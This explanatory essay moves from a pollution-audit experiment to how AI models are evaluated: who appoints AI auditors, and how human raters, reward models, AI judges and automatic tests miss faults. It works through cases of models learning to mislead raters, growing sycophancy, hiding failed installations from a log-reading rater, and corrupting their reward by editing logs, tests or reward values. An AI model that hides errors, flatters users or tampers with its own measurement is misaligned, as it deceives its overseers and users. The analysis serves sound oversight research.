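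For particulates, a harmful air pollutant, auditors reported that 7% of plants were over the limit, but the back-checks found that 59% were. Of the auditors' particulate readings, 73% were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the back-checks. A reading just under the limit is unlikely to draw a regulator's attention. The back-checks also found more very low readings than the auditors had reported, so some auditors made clean plants look dirtier than they were. This is easier to explain if those auditors wrote down a safe number without measuring anything than if they were doing their clients a favour.

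Part of the difference could have arisen even if the auditors were honest. They arranged their visits in advance, while back-checks were unannounced, so plants could have run their pollution controls only on the day of the audit. But this would hardly produce so many readings just below the limit, because emissions vary too much for plants to hit a narrow target reliably.

The new system reduced false reports of compliance by 23.4 points, leaving about 5. Under the new system, 39% of auditors' particulate readings were still just under the limit, compared with 14% of back-checks. On average across pollutants, auditors under the old system reported pollution 0.30 standard deviations below the back-checks, and the new system removed nearly 70% of this shortfall. The later version of the paper is more cautious than the 2012 draft, which claimed that the system had essentially eliminated the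 bias.

In the first year, 9 of 42 audit firms worked under both systems, and in the second year 15 of 34 did. Duflo and colleagues compared each of these firms' readings under the two systems and found that those from plants under the new system were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance. The improvement therefore can't have come only from honest firms replacing dishonest ones. Firms also changed how they reported depending on who had chosen them, who paid them and whether anyone might check their work.

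### What the plants did

About six months after the last audits, a separate survey took samples at 408 of the plants. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. Most of the reduction came from water pollution, which fell by 0.30 standard deviations. The change in air pollution was small and could have been due to chance.

The reduction came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. This is probably because the Board rarely imposed serious penalties on plants slightly over the limit, so they had little reason to respond when their auditors became honest. When one of its own inspections found a plant less than 50% over the limit, the Board threatened closure or cut off utilities in under 10% of cases, compared with over 70% when a plant was more than ten times over.

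The size of the reduction is uncertain because a few plants under the old system had extremely high readings. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the estimate fell from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations. They argue that the extreme readings were genuine because other samples from the same plants were also far above average. They also estimated, very tentatively, that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth about $7,300. Duflo and colleagues wrote in a later summary that the state government officially adopted the reforms in January 2015.

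### What a package of reforms can show

Because the researchers chose plants for the new system at random, the experiment is good evidence that the four changes together made reports more truthful. But every plant in the new system got all four changes, so comparing the two groups can't show how much each one contributed or whether all four were needed. That would have required a separate group of plants for each change or combination, and Duflo and colleagues had too few plants.

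The evidence on the individual parts of the new system is weaker. Reported pollution under the new system had been falling, presumably because the plants were getting cleaner. At the start of the second year, when pay began to depend on accuracy, it jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old system. This suggests that the bonus helped, though anything else that changed for these plants at the same time could have contributed.

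Back-checks may also improve accuracy by themselves. When the colleges began checking plants under the old system, firms with a recently back-checked client became more accurate at those plants, possibly because they realised that nobody was exempt.

The higher fee is a less convincing explanation. Duflo and colleagues estimate that taking real samples added about 26,000 rupees to an auditor's costs, while the new fee was only 21,000 above the old average price. An auditor who switched from inventing readings to measuring would have earned about 5,000 less per audit. Even in the second year, an honest auditor in the top half kept 26,500 after the extra costs, while one who invented everything and ranked in the bottom quarter kept 35,000.

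Costs varied between plants, and some auditors must already have been doing part of the work, so these averages don't describe everyone. But the averages suggest that many auditors were honest for some reason besides the pay for a single audit. They may have feared losing their certificate or their place in the scheme. An auditor who invents readings at ten plants, each with a 20% chance of a back-check, has an 89% chance that the colleges will visit at least one of them.

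Duflo and colleagues think the parts depend on each other. If plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable despite the back-checks. If the regulator assigned auditors at random but let the price stay below the cost of an audit, auditors couldn't afford to measure. And without any checks, auditors would probably just pocket a higher fee. A study by Di Tella and Schargrodsky gives this last point some support. It found that higher wages reduced corruption in hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high. The other two points are sensible, but the experiment didn't test them.

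The bonus formula also had a weakness. It averaged the differences between an auditor's readings and the back-checks, counting readings that were too high as positive and those that were too low as negative, so an auditor could offset a low reading for one pollutant with a high reading for another. Over a longer period, auditors might also start to collude with the people who check them, which Duflo and colleagues acknowledge could weaken the results.

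### Developers that test their own models

Much of what the public knows about AI systems comes from their developers. In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published an "R&D Automation Index". It reported that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic noted that it had used its own models for the ratings.

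It isn't obvious which way errors in this index would lean, because a high figure makes the product look impressive but also makes the technology look more dangerous. If the models' ratings were equally inflated in both months, the level would be too high but the increase would probably be real. If the rating standards changed between the two months, the increase could be partly an artefact. As the equivalent of a back-check, outsiders could rate a random sample of the same work without seeing the models' ratings.

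A developer can also influence a score that somebody else produces. Singh and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, studied Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on votes between the answers of two anonymous models. They found that a few companies could test many private versions of a model and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. Suppose that 27 versions are equally good and that each rating has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The best of the 27 will then score about 20 points too high on average, even though every vote is honest. This is the same selection on error as in the best of 100 patches, but here readers of the ranking don't know that any selection took place. (The operators of the ranking disputed parts of the analysis.)

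The conditions of a test matter just as much. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which people can solve. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, each from a different harness, the software that presents the tasks to a model and manages what it can remember. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used memory-management features designed by OpenAI.

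Both scores are valid. The first is better for comparing models, because every developer's model gets the same harness. The second is better evidence of what Astra can do with tools that suit it. A developer that wants to advertise will prefer the second, higher score, and OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates" the benchmark. But if the test measured hacking ability, a regulator would want the higher score, and a developer that wanted to appear safe would prefer the lower one. The foundation ran both tests and published both results, so readers could see how much the score depended on the harness.

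This example also supports letting developers run evaluations. They usually know best how to get their models to perform well, and an outsider with a generic setup may badly underestimate a dangerous ability. Developers can test a model during training, well before outsiders have it, and act on the result immediately. They can also use information that they can't safely publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) mentions details that could help malicious actors or are commercially sensitive. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that rules prescribing every technical safeguard could quickly become obsolete.

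These are good reasons for developers to run tests, but not to decide alone which tests to run and which results to publish. One compromise is for the developer to write its own assessment and an outsider to review it. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report that dealt with the automation of research. METR expected Anthropic to change the public report in the ways its review anticipated. A reviewer can find weak arguments and missing evidence, but relies partly on what the developer chooses to show.

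### Who appoints AI companies' auditors

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to set up internal controls, an internal team to check them, an external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee the reports. The accord is voluntary. As the National Law Review explains, it includes no penalties, no technical standards for what an auditor must test and no federal agency to supervise compliance. According to Kumari's *US AI accord*, it also doesn't provide for a common auditor appointed by the government. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor and will presumably pay for it.

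This is close to the old system in Gujarat, but with fewer safeguards. Gujarat certified its auditors, limited how long they could work for one plant and had a regulator that closed plants, yet its auditors still concealed most violations. But Gujarat had dozens of obscure audit firms, while AI evaluators are few and well known, and a public mistake could do them serious harm. Duflo and colleagues agree that reputation should count for more in a concentrated market, but recent American history suggests to them that it isn't enough to keep reports reliable without regulatory oversight.

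Some professional auditors want rules for their own industry. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the AI auditors, and Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues that a credible market would protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. Both writers work for companies that sell audits and could profit from stricter requirements. Still, the worry about undercutting fits what happened in Gujarat, where the price of an audit fell below the cost of doing one.

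Two weeks before the accord, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same. Anthropic's first choice was the consulting firm Accenture, and each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of evaluation over five years. Anthropic acknowledges in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that no standards exist yet for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it.

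Anthropic pays Accenture directly for evaluation. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic has said the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources, but that neither existed yet. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, and the two companies already run a joint business group. A harsh report might therefore harm their wider relationship, even if Accenture could easily do without the evaluation fee.

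On the day of the Accenture announcement, more than 100 researchers and others signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They asked that AI companies not own or govern their evaluators, have no other significant business with them, and make no payment that depends on the findings. Accenture appears to fail the second condition. The third gives limited protection, because even under a fixed fee, a company that dislikes the findings may be able to decline to renew the contract. Random assignment dealt with this problem in Gujarat, but the three conditions don't include it.

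In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company laptops and access to internal systems similar to that of its own risk assessors. METR uses its own funding and accepts no payment for risk assessments. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic can't block what METR publishes. It can remove only narrow categories of information, such as customer data and model architecture details, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. METR was the only evaluator with this level of access. Evaluators at the lowest of Anthropic's three levels need the company's permission to publish.

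An evaluator that takes no money from a company can still depend on it. Evaluators need access to models to do their work, and AI companies have given METR access and free use of theirs. Access could therefore influence evaluators as a fee would, if they expected to lose it after a critical report. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* mentions similar concerns among researchers. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, have also questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replies that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. None of this is evidence that METR's findings are biased, but the absence of company funding doesn't rule out bias.

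OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements for assessments by METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that their access falls short of what Altman promised. Apollo, for example, has a team of six inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report that.

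Between September and November 2026, outsiders gained a good deal of access and some freedom to publish, but Anthropic and OpenAI still chose who evaluated them. Using more than one evaluator could help. The signatories of the open letter asked companies to use several and let them explain where their conclusions differ, and *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, in Issues in Science and Technology, recommends evaluators with different incentives. The back-checks in Gujarat were informative because the colleges measured the same pollutants at the same places as the auditors. OpenAI's four evaluators mostly cover different subjects, so if one is too lenient, the other three reports may not reveal it.

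## What raters, reward models and automatic tests can detect

Even a measurer with no stake in the result can reward only what affects their judgment. If the software company's rater can't tell a faulty patch from a working one, she gives both the same score, and training the coding assistant on her scores doesn't favor the working patch.

Suppose 80 of 100 patches work, and she would notice the fault in 12 of the other 20 and miss it in 8. She approves 88. Training then removes every fault she would notice. If half of those 12 patches now work and the other half have faults she misses, she approves all 100, of which 86 work. The assistant produces 6 more working patches than before, but she approves 12 more. She used to catch 60% of the faulty patches and now catches none, although she is as careful as before.

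AI developers mainly use four kinds of measurer: human raters, reward models, AI judges and automatic tests. Each misses different things.

### Human raters

A human rater reads an answer and scores it, or reads two and picks the better one. Raters often have only a few minutes, so they judge by signs of quality they can see quickly. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people who evaluated language models' answers relied heavily on length, formality and the number of citations. These signs have some value, because a careful answer is often longer and better sourced. But a model can add length and citations without making an answer more careful, so training on such ratings will probably produce longer answers with more citations.

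Raters also tend to be less critical of answers they agree with. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) showed people chains of reasoning, some with errors. Their trust depended most on whether they agreed with the model's conclusion, even when the reasoning was flawed. People who noticed an error trusted the model much less, but those who missed it trusted the model about as much as people who saw reasoning without errors. Omissions were the hardest errors to notice.

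Asking raters what they find helpful doesn't reliably show what helps them judge answers. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026), 50 participants evaluated answers with the model's reasoning laid out in different ways. Their preferences, their success at checking the answers and how well their trust matched the model's accuracy did not align.

In the best-known experiment on training against such judgments, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained language models with about 7 billion parameters on two tasks. They reported it in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback). In the first task, the model picked one of two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for it. Its reward came from a reward model fitted either to people's judgments of such arguments or to general preferences from Chatbot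 Arena. In the second, the model wrote programs and was rewarded when a program passed the two simplest tests available. Using only these tests was meant to imitate raters, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

Then 35 people judged the answers, with three minutes for each, and 10 students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each. Correctness barely changed in training, but approval rose:

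| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The last two columns cover only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training. Without this restriction, raters would also miss a larger share of errors if training had only corrected the obvious ones, as with the 100 patches. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so carelessness doesn't explain the result either. Those programs were harder to read, and some faulty ones passed every test a student wrote. When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead, correctness improved and the model misled raters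 far less often.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later reported serious problems in the code. The reward models scored arguments about a passage without seeing the passage. The model in training saw a version cut so short that, according to GPT-4o, 86% to 88% of the questions could no longer be answered. It therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it could still learn to write convincing arguments. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original set-up, the trained model chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

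They then repeated the training with the general reward model, this time using full passages, a newer language model and a prompt to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward rose.

This rerun doesn't settle the matter, because it covered one of the three settings and included no human raters. When Chandna and colleagues went back to the shortened passages but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the missing text can't fully explain the original result. In the programming task, the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of programs, which may have encouraged dense code. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat that training.

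Wen and colleagues answered that limited information was part of the design, because real raters can't check long passages either. This is a fair point about raters, but it doesn't justify hiding most of the passage from the model. The experiment is reasonable evidence that a model learns to persuade when neither it nor the reward has access to the facts, but weak evidence about how often ordinary training has this effect. Chandna and colleagues accept the general claim that optimising for people's feedback creates an incentive to mislead them, and say this has happened in products trained on user feedback.

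### Reward models

Developers usually fit a reward model to raters' comparisons with the Bradley–Terry model. This assumes that each answer has a score r, and that the probability of a rater preferring answer A to answer B is

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

If two responses have equal scores, the predicted probability that a rater prefers either one is 50%. The probability that the rater prefers the higher-scored response is 73% if the scores differ by 1, and 95% if they differ by 3. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it until its scores make the raters' actual choices as likely as possible.

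Only differences between scores matter, so adding 5 to the score of every answer to a question doesn't change the probabilities. A score of 12 therefore means little by itself, and scores for different questions are not directly comparable. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published recipe for training a language model, describes these scores as unbounded and noisy. In one dataset with very long answers, the reward model gave high scores both to the answers people had preferred and to those they had rejected. The recipe subtracts a penalty for length from the score.

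The comparisons record which answer a rater chose but not why. If raters choose longer answers because they look thorough, the reward model can end up rewarding length itself. Wen and colleagues cite a study by Singhal and colleagues in which a language model wrote longer, worse answers after being trained against a reward model based on upvotes from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites.

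Sycophancy can start in the same way. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) considers questions in which a user reveals a false belief. It compares every answer that agrees with the user to every answer that corrects them. The raters' bias towards agreement is the average of log(p/(1 − p)) over these pairs, where p is the probability that raters prefer the agreeing answer. If the Bradley–Terry model describes the raters correctly, the reward model gives agreeing answers a higher average score exactly when this bias is positive. Optimising the language model slightly against that reward then makes it more sycophantic.

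Optimising harder can turn a mild bias into a strong habit. Suppose raters prefer agreement 60% of the time, that all agreeing answers get the same reward and that all correcting answers do too. The difference in reward is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If training maximises the reward minus 1/β times the KL divergence, it multiplies the odds of an agreeing answer by 1.5 to the power β. For a model that originally agreed with 20% of false beliefs, the results are:

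| β | Share of false beliefs the model agrees with |
|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 20% |
| 1 | 27% |
| 5 | 65% |
| 10 | 94% |

No rater wanted a model that agrees 94% of the time, and a good many of them preferred the correction.

However, a majority for agreement isn't enough to cause this. Suppose that raters prefer agreement by 60 to 40 in nine pairs out of ten, but that in the tenth the correction is so clear that 99% choose it. Raters still choose agreement in 54% of all comparisons, but the average log-odds of agreement is −0.09, so the reward slightly favours correction, because the one strong preference for correction outweighs the nine mild preferences for agreement.

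Shapira and colleagues measured how common the bias is using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's answer. For each question, they told a model to write 64 responses agreeing with the user and 64 correcting the user, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on 30% to 40% of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring of N responses made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the rest. The proportion could be different in ordinary use, because the model may respond differently when it isn't told to agree or correct.

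A rater might prefer answers that agree with the user because agreement can seem kinder, or because the rater may share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the effect of shared mistakes is strongest when the person who asked the question also rates the answers, as on Chatbot Arena. This would be easy to test by having someone else rate the answers.

### A rater who sees only the log

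More time or expertise would help with many of these errors, but not when a rater can't see what happened. *When Your AIs Deceive You*, by Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), studies raters who reason well but see only part of what happened.

Suppose the company's assistant has to install a program on a user's computer, and the installation fails half the time. A success is worth 6, and doing nothing is worth 0. A failure is worth −5 if the assistant reports the error and −7 if it hides the error, because the user finds out later. The rater sees only the log, which shows successes and reported errors. If the log doesn't mention the program, the assistant either did nothing or hid a failure. The rater thinks there is a 20% chance that it hid a failure.

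To her, a silent log is worth 0.2 × (−7), or −1.4, while a reported error is worth −5. She therefore prefers the run that hid the error, and according to the Bradley–Terry formula she would choose it 97% of the time. Over many installations, the assistant's three options compare as follows:

| What the assistant does | Average value, as the rater sees it | True average value |
|---|---|---|
| Tries, and reports any error | 0.5 | 0.5 |
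| Tries, and hides any error | 2.3 | −0.5 |
| Does nothing | −1.4 | 0 |

Training on her choices would select the worst of the three. She would prefer a silent log to an honest report unless she thought the silent log was at least 71% likely to hide a failure.

Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. The assistant looks better to the rater because it makes her overestimate its work by more, whether or not it intends to deceive her. They also describe the opposite problem, overjustification, in which an assistant does worse work so that the rater won't underestimate it. Their example is a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting explaining last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next. An assistant could similarly fill its log with details the user doesn't want.

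*When Your AIs Deceive You* proves that a policy that looks best to the rater but isn't must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with a policy that is best but doesn't look it. The theorem assumes that there are unlimited comparisons and that what the rater sees depends only on what happened, not on chance. It also assumes that the rater doesn't know the policy and follows the Bradley–Terry formula, using the value she expects given what she sees. If she knew exactly how the assistant behaved and reasoned perfectly, she would know that a silent log meant a hidden failure, and the problem would disappear.

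A developer who knew what the rater believed could try to correct for those beliefs. Lang and colleagues simulated four cases with an artificial rater. Ordinary training never found the best policy, while training that accounted for the rater's limited view found it in three cases, once by luck. In the fourth, the comparisons didn't contain enough information, because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant would have hidden an error. A developer can't learn how much the rater would mind the hiding from any number of comparisons of such logs.

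The way to catch a missed failure depends on whether the record contains evidence of it. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) distinguishes failures that no available signal could reveal from those that a signal would reveal if somebody monitored it. If the log leaves out an error, a second rater reading the same log won't find it, so someone has to inspect the computer. A simple search program would be enough if the error is on line 4,000 of the log and nobody reads that far.

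### AI judges

An AI judge is a language model that follows written instructions to score an answer or pick the better of two. It is much cheaper than a human rater, and developers can change what it rewards by editing the instructions. But in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out that the reward then inherits the judge's blind spots and its biases about language. If a judge gives higher scores to its own style of writing, training on those scores rewards a model for copying that style, whether or not the answers improve.

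AI judges can do well on narrow questions whose answers are visible in the text. In *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026), judges decided whether one output showed a particular reasoning strategy, such as backtracking, more clearly than another. On 200 outputs, they agreed with human annotators 82% of the time. Judging whether the reasoning is correct is often harder.

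*RiddleBench* (2025) tested this with two models that are now old, using one to judge the other's wrong answers to logic puzzles. The judge accepted the flawed reasoning as sound in 45.2% of cases. When asked to re-check the reasoning it had wrongly accepted, it reversed its verdict only 4.4% of the time, so asking it twice was no substitute for a second judge. In a separate test, it had to choose between a correct and an incorrect answer, and it ran out of space for its reasoning in 55% of cases.

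Wording can also mislead judges. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning* (2025) compared a judge with two human raters on 100 responses to harmful requests. The judge gave consistently higher safety scores than the raters. It sometimes rated harmful content as too safe when the language was neutral, and it often mistook a model's decision to refine a search for a refusal to help. Judges that monitor AI agents also seem to depend on wording. In *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026) quote figures showing that judges caught 62% of reward hacks when they read the agent's commentary but 44% when they saw only its actions, with 5% false alarms in both cases.

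Developers can narrow a judge's task by asking whether an answer meets each requirement on a checklist, instead of asking how good the answer is. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) found that training on checklists did better on most benchmarks than training on existing reward models. One leading reward model, Skywork, did much better on AlpacaEval but made the trained model worse on IFEval and FollowBench, which test instruction following.

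AlpacaEval relies on an AI judge's overall preference, while IFEval uses programs to check specific requirements, such as a word limit. A reward model may share some of the AI judge's preferences, and training on it would then raise the judge's score more than it improved the answers. This could explain the pattern, but the comparison doesn't show whether it happened. Like any other measure, a checklist can leave qualities out.

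The same work found that specialised reward models predicted people's preferences on RewardBench, a standard test, much better than checklists did, but were generally worse for training. Other research it cites also found that a reward model's accuracy is a poor guide to its usefulness in training. This is probably because such tests mostly reflect ordinary answers, as rank accuracy does in best-of-n selection.

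### Automatic tests

An automatic test runs a program or compares an answer with a stored solution. It usually gives the same result for the same work, and a persuasive explanation doesn't affect that result. It can still pass faulty work if it covers too little, or reject correct work if the test is wrong.

Narrow test coverage matters most for rare faults. If a fault shows up on 5% of inputs, two randomly chosen tests have about a 10% chance of catching it. With 34 tests, the average per problem in the dataset Wen and colleagues used, the chance is 83%. But if the fault shows up on 1% of inputs, 34 tests have only a 29% chance of catching it. A good tester does better by choosing inputs where programs often fail.

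Tests of a final answer also cannot show how a model reached it. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) analysed 10,734 pieces of reasoning from three small language models and found that 50% to 69% of correct answers, depending on the model, rested on flawed reasoning. These figures depend on the cutoff the paper chose on its own scale of soundness, and larger models may do better. Such flaws may not matter to someone who needs only one number, but they matter to a student who wants to learn the method, and a method that worked by luck may fail on the next problem.

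Tests that reject correct work are harder to notice, because a failed test normally looks like a failure by the model. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real programming problems that people had already screened for faults. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of them. At least 82 of those (59.4%), or about 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that rejected correct solutions. The proportion is probably lower among the other 362, because OpenAI chose to audit problems that models often failed.

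The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. The two faults make each other worse, because a model that has memorized the original solution can pass a test that requires some arbitrary detail of it, while a model that writes a different but equally correct solution fails. A higher score might then reflect better memory. OpenAI said the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. It also estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a similar benchmark, are flawed. Both figures come from OpenAI, whose models compete on these benchmarks.

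Faulty tests do a different kind of damage when they serve as a reward. If a test rejects a correct patch over the wording of an error message, training pushes the assistant to put effort into guessing what the test's author expected instead of writing patches that work.

### Comparing and combining them

The four measurers differ in what they cost and in what they get wrong:

| Measurer | Cost | What it covers | Consistency | Usual direction of error |
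|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | High for every judgment | Whatever they can see and check in the time | Moderate | Too generous to plausible or agreeable answers |
| Reward models | Low once people have made the comparisons | Qualities that affected the raters' choices | High | Like the raters', plus errors on unfamiliar answers |
| AI judges | Low | Qualities in their instructions that they can recognise | Often high, even when wrong | Often too generous to fluent or neutral wording |
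| Automatic tests | Low to run, but good ones take work to write | Only the behaviour tested | Very high | Too generous if narrow, too harsh if faulty |

Wen and colleagues paid raters $1.50 or $3 to judge each answer and $1 to $9 to judge each program. When two raters judged the same programs, their judgments had a correlation of only 0.63.

Combining measurers helps if they make different mistakes. Suppose a rater misses 40% of faulty patches and a set of tests misses 30%. If their misses are independent, only 12% of faulty patches get past both, or an average of 2.4 of the original 20. If the rater also misses everything the tests miss, 6 get through, the same number as with the tests alone. Requiring both to approve can also reject more working patches, up to 10% if each wrongly rejects 5%.

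Overlap between two measurers' blind spots matters more in training, because the faults that survive will mostly be the ones both miss. A rater and a set of tests combine fairly well. The rater may see that a patch merely memorises the tested inputs, and the tests may catch errors in tidy code that the rater would approve. A reward model fitted to the rater's choices would add little, since it has learned her mistakes, and so would an AI judge trained on the same comparisons.

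Measurers can share errors even if neither has learned from the other. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, the students wrote a few simple tests for each program, much like the two simple tests used as the reward. The correlation between that reward and the students' judgments was 0.59, almost as high as the correlation between two raters. Because of this similarity, the reward was a realistic imitation of human raters, but the raters were a weak check on it.

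In the installation problem, the company could inspect the user's computer after some runs and have the rater read only the log for the rest. Lang and colleagues mention combining complete checks, which take more resources, with partial ones that take fewer. If the rater still believed that only 20% of silent logs hid a failure, the company would have to inspect about 64% of the runs with silent logs to remove the advantage of hiding errors. But she could also learn from a few inspections that most silent logs hide a failure, and she would then mark down all of them, including those that nobody inspects.

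## When the measured system can alter its own measurement

The assistant that hid its failed installations controlled only what it reported. With wider access to the company's computers, it could also edit the log afterwards, replace the tests or influence the person who reads the results. Tampering means raising a score by changing the instrument, the record or the measurer, whereas gaming leaves all three unchanged.

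### Where gaming ends

Gaming can usually be distinguished from tampering by measuring the same work again with the original tests, an untouched record, or a rater who has had no contact with the agent. If the score stays the same, the agent was gaming a measure that was poor from the start. If the score drops, the agent had tampered with the measurement. For example, a patch that handles only the tested inputs still passes the original tests, but a patch that rewrites the tests fails once somebody restores them.

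A pupil may change an answer during an exam, but making the same change that evening is tampering, because by then the answer sheet is a record of what he wrote before time ran out. The action alone therefore doesn't determine whether he has tampered. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) make a similar point about learning systems in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*. Whether an agent has tampered with its reward function depends on which part of its surroundings counts as the reward function, and on conditions the user took for granted, such as that the agent would leave the code alone.

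Suppose a firm cleans only the air around the town's pollution sensor. A new sensor in the same place would give the same low reading, so this counts as gaming under the fresh-copy test. The reading is correct at the sensor, but the air there no longer represents the air in the rest of the town.

Everitt and colleagues would probably call this tampering. They say an agent tampers with the input to its reward if it pushes the relationship between the observations and the relevant facts outside the range the designers intended. A robot that turns its head stays within that range, but one that puts a picture in front of its camera doesn't, even though the camera still shows whatever is in front of it. They first say that tampering excludes gaming, but later call input tampering a variety of gaming. Whether it is called tampering or gaming, a second sensor across town would help where a lock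 on the first wouldn't.

The hardest case is an assistant that persuades its rater to want something else. Suppose the company wants short, plain code, and the assistant convinces the rater that long commentary is a sign of quality. A fresh rater would give the old, lower score, so this looks like tampering. But a fresh rater's score would also differ if the assistant had shown the first rater that a feature she liked would expose customers' passwords, and that change of mind helps the company. The fresh-copy test shows that the rater has changed, but someone still has to check whether the change served the goal.

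That check is possible here because the goal belongs to the company. If the rater is the user, and the goal is whatever she wants, persuasion changes both the goal and the measure, so no gap appears between them. Everitt and colleagues mention Stuart Russell's hypothesis that social media algorithms influence users' emotions to get more "likes". One could ask what a user would have wanted if the algorithm had been neutral, but someone would have to decide what counts as neutral.

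Neither gaming nor tampering requires the agent to have bad intentions. NIST (2025), the American standards agency, argues that a measurement's validity depends on whether a solution violates the evaluator's intent, and that the model's own intent is a separate issue. It defines evaluation cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how it was implemented, in a way that invalidates the measurement. This definition covers both gaming and tampering, which suits an agency that wants valid scores, but the two need different fixes.

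### A reward channel that the agent can corrupt

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, describe the problem formally. An agent moves between states. Each state has a true reward between 0 and 1, which is what the designer wants the agent to maximise, but the agent receives

observed reward = C(state, true reward).

The corruption function, C, returns the true reward unchanged where the channel works. In one of the paper's examples, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, so in that state C returns 1 whatever the true reward is. Since the robot's actions determine its state, they also determine whether the channel works.

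The same function describes a real agent that learned to play a boat-racing game. The agent earned a high score by going in circles and hitting the same targets, but it lost every race. The scoring hadn't changed, so this was gaming rather than tampering. The formula doesn't distinguish between the two, because it covers any difference between observed and true reward.

For a two-state example, suppose that the coding assistant's log is either intact or altered. While the log is intact, the assistant works, and earns a true and observed reward of 0.75 a day because 75% of its patches work. Altering the log takes one day, which earns nothing. An altered log then records a perfect day, for an observed reward of 1, whether or not the assistant writes any patches. The results over 100 days are:

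| Policy | Observed reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Work every day | 75 | 75 |
| Alter the log on the first day, then do nothing | 99 | 0 |

The best policy by observed reward is to corrupt the channel. Over four days the two policies would tie at 3, and over fewer days honest work would win. In general, if a share p of the assistant's patches work, altering the log pays when the number of days exceeds

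1/(1 − p).

With 98% of patches working, that is 50 days. An agent that already does nearly perfect work has less to gain from tampering.

In their later paper, Everitt and colleagues let the reward function itself change over time. An agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area, and its designer wants only diamonds there, so a diamond should count as 1 and a rock as −1. By mistake, the program starts with these values reversed. The agent can visit the user, who corrects them, or step on tiles that change each value directly. If there is one diamond and one rock, its main options are:

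| Plan | Observed reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the mistaken values and deliver the rock | 1 | −1 |
| Visit the user, then deliver the diamond | 1 | 1 |
| Set both values to 1 and deliver both | 2 | 0 |

An agent that maximises observed reward picks the last plan. But the user's correction also changes the reward function, so an agent that prevented every change would keep the original mistake.

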